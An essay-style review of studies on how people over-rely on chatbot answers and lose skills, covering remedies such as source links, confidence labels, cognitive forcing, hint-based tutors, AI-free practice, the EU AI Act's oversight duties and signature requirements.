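Many chatbots now show links to their sources, and these seem to help somewhat. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested them on 308 US adults who answered hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Everyone saw an AI's answer, which came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table gives the share of people who ended up agreeing with the AI:

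| What came with the answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but adding an explanation removed most of the protection against wrong answers. Even in the best version, people accepted two thirds of the wrong answers, partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot study.

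In that trial, 189 of the 308 participants didn't click on any source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37% of the time, although the linked pages were mostly accurate. The figure was 24% for people who ignored the links they were given. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users of several chatbots also rarely clicked on references. ChatGPT's users clicked the most, at about 12%. People were mostly satisfied with the answers anyway.

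When the evidence is on the same screen as an AI's answer, people don't have to look for it elsewhere. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two evidence documents that opened in the same window. Participants rated the evidence as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong, and used it less when they also had a written explanation. But people can find evidence useful and still miss the AI's errors.

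Reading the sources an AI cites can help people judge its answer. In the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues, the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated its citations thought at least one supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. Doctors who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one 77% of the time when they saw support in a citation, and 34% of the time when they didn't. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer from the AI, doctors who had started with the right answer mostly gave it up.

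Whether an AI's explanation reduces overreliance may depend on how easy the explanation is to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem.

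Suppose the chatbot's answer is that the manufacturer's debt fell "because the company repaid several loans early". This explanation sounds informed, but the analyst would have to go through the accounts to check it. If the answer instead supports the claim with last year's debt of $400 million, this year's debt of $448 million and the page number, she can check both figures in a minute. She may notice the error without looking them up, because the figures contradict the claim that debt fell. In the trial with the question about Brazil, people accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

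### Showing doubt

A chatbot can also indicate a confidence level for its answer, but people interpret it differently. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users, who all wanted this information. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

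The same researchers then showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, maths and medicine. Labels giving the AI's confidence or its sources slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed, but made no difference once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured impressions, so it can't show whether the labels would have stopped anyone from acting on a wrong answer.

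Warnings and hedged wording can make people reject right answers along with wrong ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 people that compared three remedies: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on words with high model uncertainty, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test. But they generally didn't make people better at telling when to rely on the AI, and in some groups people became more confident after relying on it badly. *PaperTrail* (2026) adds that highlighting and withheld answers often slowed people down.

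*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports more encouraging results from three simulated diagnosis experiments, in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. A biased AI tends to err in the same direction, so its errors are probably easier to watch for than a chatbot's, which are less consistent.

### Answering before the AI does

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgements. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied this idea, known as cognitive forcing, to AI advice. They analysed data from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion,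 or ask to see it.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the forcing groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice straight away. The forcing groups picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the others. People without AI got 49% right on the same pictures, so forcing undid a little less than half of the damage from bad advice. Across all the questions, people with AI did equally well with and without forcing, and better than people without AI. The forcing designs didn't differ reliably from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than a simple delay.

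Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed AI-written drafts along with the AI's plan for writing them. Before judging a draft, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, and others had to say what would change if one of its steps were different. The assumptions group missed the fewest errors and the what-if group missed the most, but neither clearly differed from the group that was asked no questions. In an adjusted analysis, the assumptions group judged drafts less accurately than the group without questions, which conflicts with the paper's main conclusion.

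Working alone first may help only when there is enough time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay justifying a decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and a chatbot was available for part of that time, all of it or none. The scores mainly reflect how many valid arguments each essay contained:

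| When the chatbot was available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did best when they had the chatbot from the start. Among people given 30 minutes, those who started without it scored about a point higher than those who had it from the start. This reversal is statistically clear overall, but the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes could be due to chance. With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot at the end also wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it. People who had it throughout remembered less of the documents than people without it. An employer who tells staff to write their own draft first without extending the deadline may therefore get worse work.

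### Why do people dislike the designs that make them think?

Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. In *To Trust or to Think*, people rated the forcing designs as more complex. The more they liked and trusted the version they used, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. In the study of AI plans, people found the what-if questions more helpful, although they missed the most errors when they had those questions. A company that chooses a design by user ratings could easily choose one with which people miss more errors.

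The dislike is also partly reasonable. Suppose a design adds 30 seconds to each answer and cuts the share of wrong answers people accept from 64% to 48%, as in Buçinca's experiment. If the AI is wrong once in 100 answers, the design adds 50 minutes of waiting per 100 answers and prevents 0.16 errors, or about five hours of waiting for each error prevented. That could be well worth it for prescriptions but far too long for recipes. Users notice every delay but rarely learn that they avoided an error. It would make more sense to force a pause only where an error would be serious, but there is often no way for the chatbot to determine what the answer is for.

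Forcing may also be most helpful to the people who need it least. In Buçinca's experiment, when the AI was wrong, forcing clearly increased the number of fully correct choices among people who enjoy effortful thinking, but the gain for everyone else was small enough to be due to chance. Both groups got better at the easier part of the task, spotting the right ingredient to replace.

### Hints, and feedback on delegating

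The best-tested way to keep skills is to use a chatbot that gives hints instead of answers, which prevented the harm to exam results in the Turkish school trial. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer similar learning modes, but a student who wants the answer can usually switch to the ordinary chatbot. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them depend on the system more.

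Maier and colleagues had 704 UK adults practise nine fraction problems and then solve six alone. During practice, most had an assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer only on request. Between problems, some saw a message describing how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their skills. Others earned points: 10 for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the answer.

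| Group | Practice problems on which people took the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

With the groups combined, people with feedback scored about 65% and people with AI but no feedback scored about 60%. Feedback brought scores back to roughly the level of people who had never had the AI. It seems to have worked by breaking the habit of taking full answers. After taking one full answer, people took the next one 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. Points made people use the assistant less overall but didn't clearly reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores. The points had no cash value, so a real reward might work better.

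The evidence for feedback is thin. Maier and colleagues planned to test only for an improvement, which is legitimate but makes a positive result easier to get. Under the more usual two-sided test, the gain in scores would narrowly miss significance. The unaided test also came straight after practice, so despite the paper's title, the experiment measured a short-term effect and provides little evidence about deskilling over months.

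How readily the assistant gives full answers by default may matter as much as the feedback. People with the plain assistant didn't do clearly worse than people without AI, and fewer than 40% of them ever asked for a full answer. In the fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, where one word was enough to get the solution, 61% said they had used the AI mainly for answers. The two experiments differ in other ways, but requiring people to ask twice is a very simple remedy that researchers could easily test by itself.

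Richardson and colleagues propose AI assistants that leave learners to attempt and revise work themselves, and audits that measure how much of that work people still do. Neither proposal has been tested in a trial.

### Scheduled work without AI

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the easiest of these harms to treat in principle, because the remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. Doctors suggested ways to protect skills in two letters responding to the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov want trainees to have regular sessions with the AI off and structured tests of competence. Van de Sande and colleagues want clinics to schedule practice without AI, in routine work or simulation, and to record performance with and without AI separately. Neither letter reports a test of whether these measures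 preserve skill.

Aviation has relied on the idea for much longer. Airlines regularly test their pilots in simulators, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. The evidence that this works is mostly indirect. The airline pilots Casner studied could still fly by hand despite little practice, but they struggled to navigate without the computer, which they never practised. If office work is similar, the analyst should spend her AI-free time building debt tables and looking for figures that can't be right, which would probably do more for her ability to check than polishing paragraphs. Nobody knows how often she would need to practise.

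Doctors who practice without AI on real patients may miss more adenomas. If AI helped a hospital as much as it helped the US veterans' hospitals, switching it off for a tenth of colonoscopies would mean finding adenomas in about five fewer patients per 1,000. Simulators and recorded examinations avoid this harm, if skill at spotting polyps in a recording carries over to live examinations. An analyst can practice by building a table herself and then comparing it with the chatbot's, which only takes extra time.

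Keeping separate records of how people perform without AI is sensible, but it reveals a decline slowly. A clinic would need about 800 examinations without AI in each of the two periods it compares to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%. One doctor might take years to do that many. Tests with planted errors are much more efficient, because every item has a known answer. A law firm could give each partner 20 faulty AI briefs a year and count the errors they catch, with no risk to any client.

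### Rules at work and in school

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and marking exams. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since most people already know that AI makes mistakes and still accept many of them.

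These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Even then, Article 14 would cover few of the errors that reached courts and clients. Haber, in *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, argues that the Act focuses on institutions that deploy AI and generally overlooks individual professionals who use tools such as ChatGPT. A self-employed lawyer can count as a deployer under the Act, but using a chatbot to draft a client's brief isn't on the high-risk list. Haber would prefer rules that help prevent errors and also contain and correct them after publication. Newspapers and chatbots repeated EY's loyalty report, which supports the case for such rules, but Haber's proposal is a framework of principles that nobody has tried.

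Employers' own policies have a poor record in the known incidents. Deloitte broke its own policy, and the lawyer in *Leiske* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. These cases don't show how often policies succeed, because a bad draft that a policy stopped would not become public.

Some law schools, including Berkeley's, now bar AI from most coursework, according to Hicks. In a 2026 survey, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. A ban protects practice only if students obey it, and schools can't easily tell whether they do at home. A ban is easier to enforce in supervised exams. Students could still prepare for jobs that use AI by first learning to research and write without it, then learning to find errors in AI drafts. A firm that hires from several schools could measure whether graduates of the stricter ones check AI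 output better.

### Does a required signature improve checking?

A signature makes it clear who is to blame for an error, but it improves checking only if it changes what the signer does before signing. No trial seems to have compared the same AI-assisted work with and without a required signature.

The nearest evidence concerns accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported that people doing simulated flight tasks showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Le and Kunz's warranty experiment also suggests that it matters whether people are accountable for the result or only for following the procedure. A signature makes the signer accountable for the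 result if it certifies that every cited case exists and says what the signer claims, but not if it certifies only that the signer has reviewed the document.

A certificate might also work as a reminder. The best-known study of this kind of reminder reported in 2012 that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top. Larger experiments failed to replicate the finding, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 because some of its data appeared to be fabricated.

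Requiring a signature can also shift blame onto someone who had no real chance to catch the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Suppose a company has one employee approve 200 AI drafts a day. At two minutes each, that takes six hours and 40 minutes, so she has time for a five-minute check on only a few. Her signature shields the company from blame but gives its customers almost no protection from errors. Before requiring a signature, an employer should at least make sure that the signer has the sources and time to check each draft and the authority to reject it.

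### Who should act?

Courts have mostly made users responsible for checking AI output, and there is a good case for that. A lawyer knows what a brief is for and what harm an error would do, and can read the decisions it cites. The case for making users responsible for keeping their skills is weaker. People often don't notice that they have learned less, as the Turkish students didn't, so they can hardly tell when they need more practice.

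Employers control deadlines, how many drafts each reviewer checks, and whether staff get time to work without AI. They also keep much of the benefit when staff work faster. But each firm can save money by leaving training to its competitors, as with hiring juniors.

Liu and colleagues put more of the responsibility on developers. They compare an AI assistant to a mentor who solves every problem a student brings. A good mentor would eventually make the student try, but current assistants are "optimized for providing instant and complete responses". They want developers to build systems that also support people's long-term competence. Developers have known about overreliance for some time. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on it and reported that explanations designed to help users check answers, first-person expressions of doubt, and having the AI critique its own answers all helped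 reduce it.

Developers can reasonably reply that most adults who ask a question want the answer, and that a chatbot can't tell a student avoiding homework from an engineer fixing an outage. A company that made its chatbot slower or more demanding could also lose customers to one that didn't. The experiment by Maier and colleagues suggests a compromise. Its assistant started with guidance but gave the full answer to anyone who asked.

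For some errors, it is fairly clear who should do the checking. If a developer makes a legal assistant look up every case before citing it, millions of users don't have to repeat the search, so leaving that check to each user is wasteful. But only the lawyer can judge whether the case helps her client. It is harder to decide who should be responsible for maintaining workers' skills. A worker has the most to lose if her skills weaken, but she can't easily notice it happening, and her employer may not bear the loss if she leaves. The developer may even benefit, since a customer who can no longer do the work alone is less likely to cancel her subscription.
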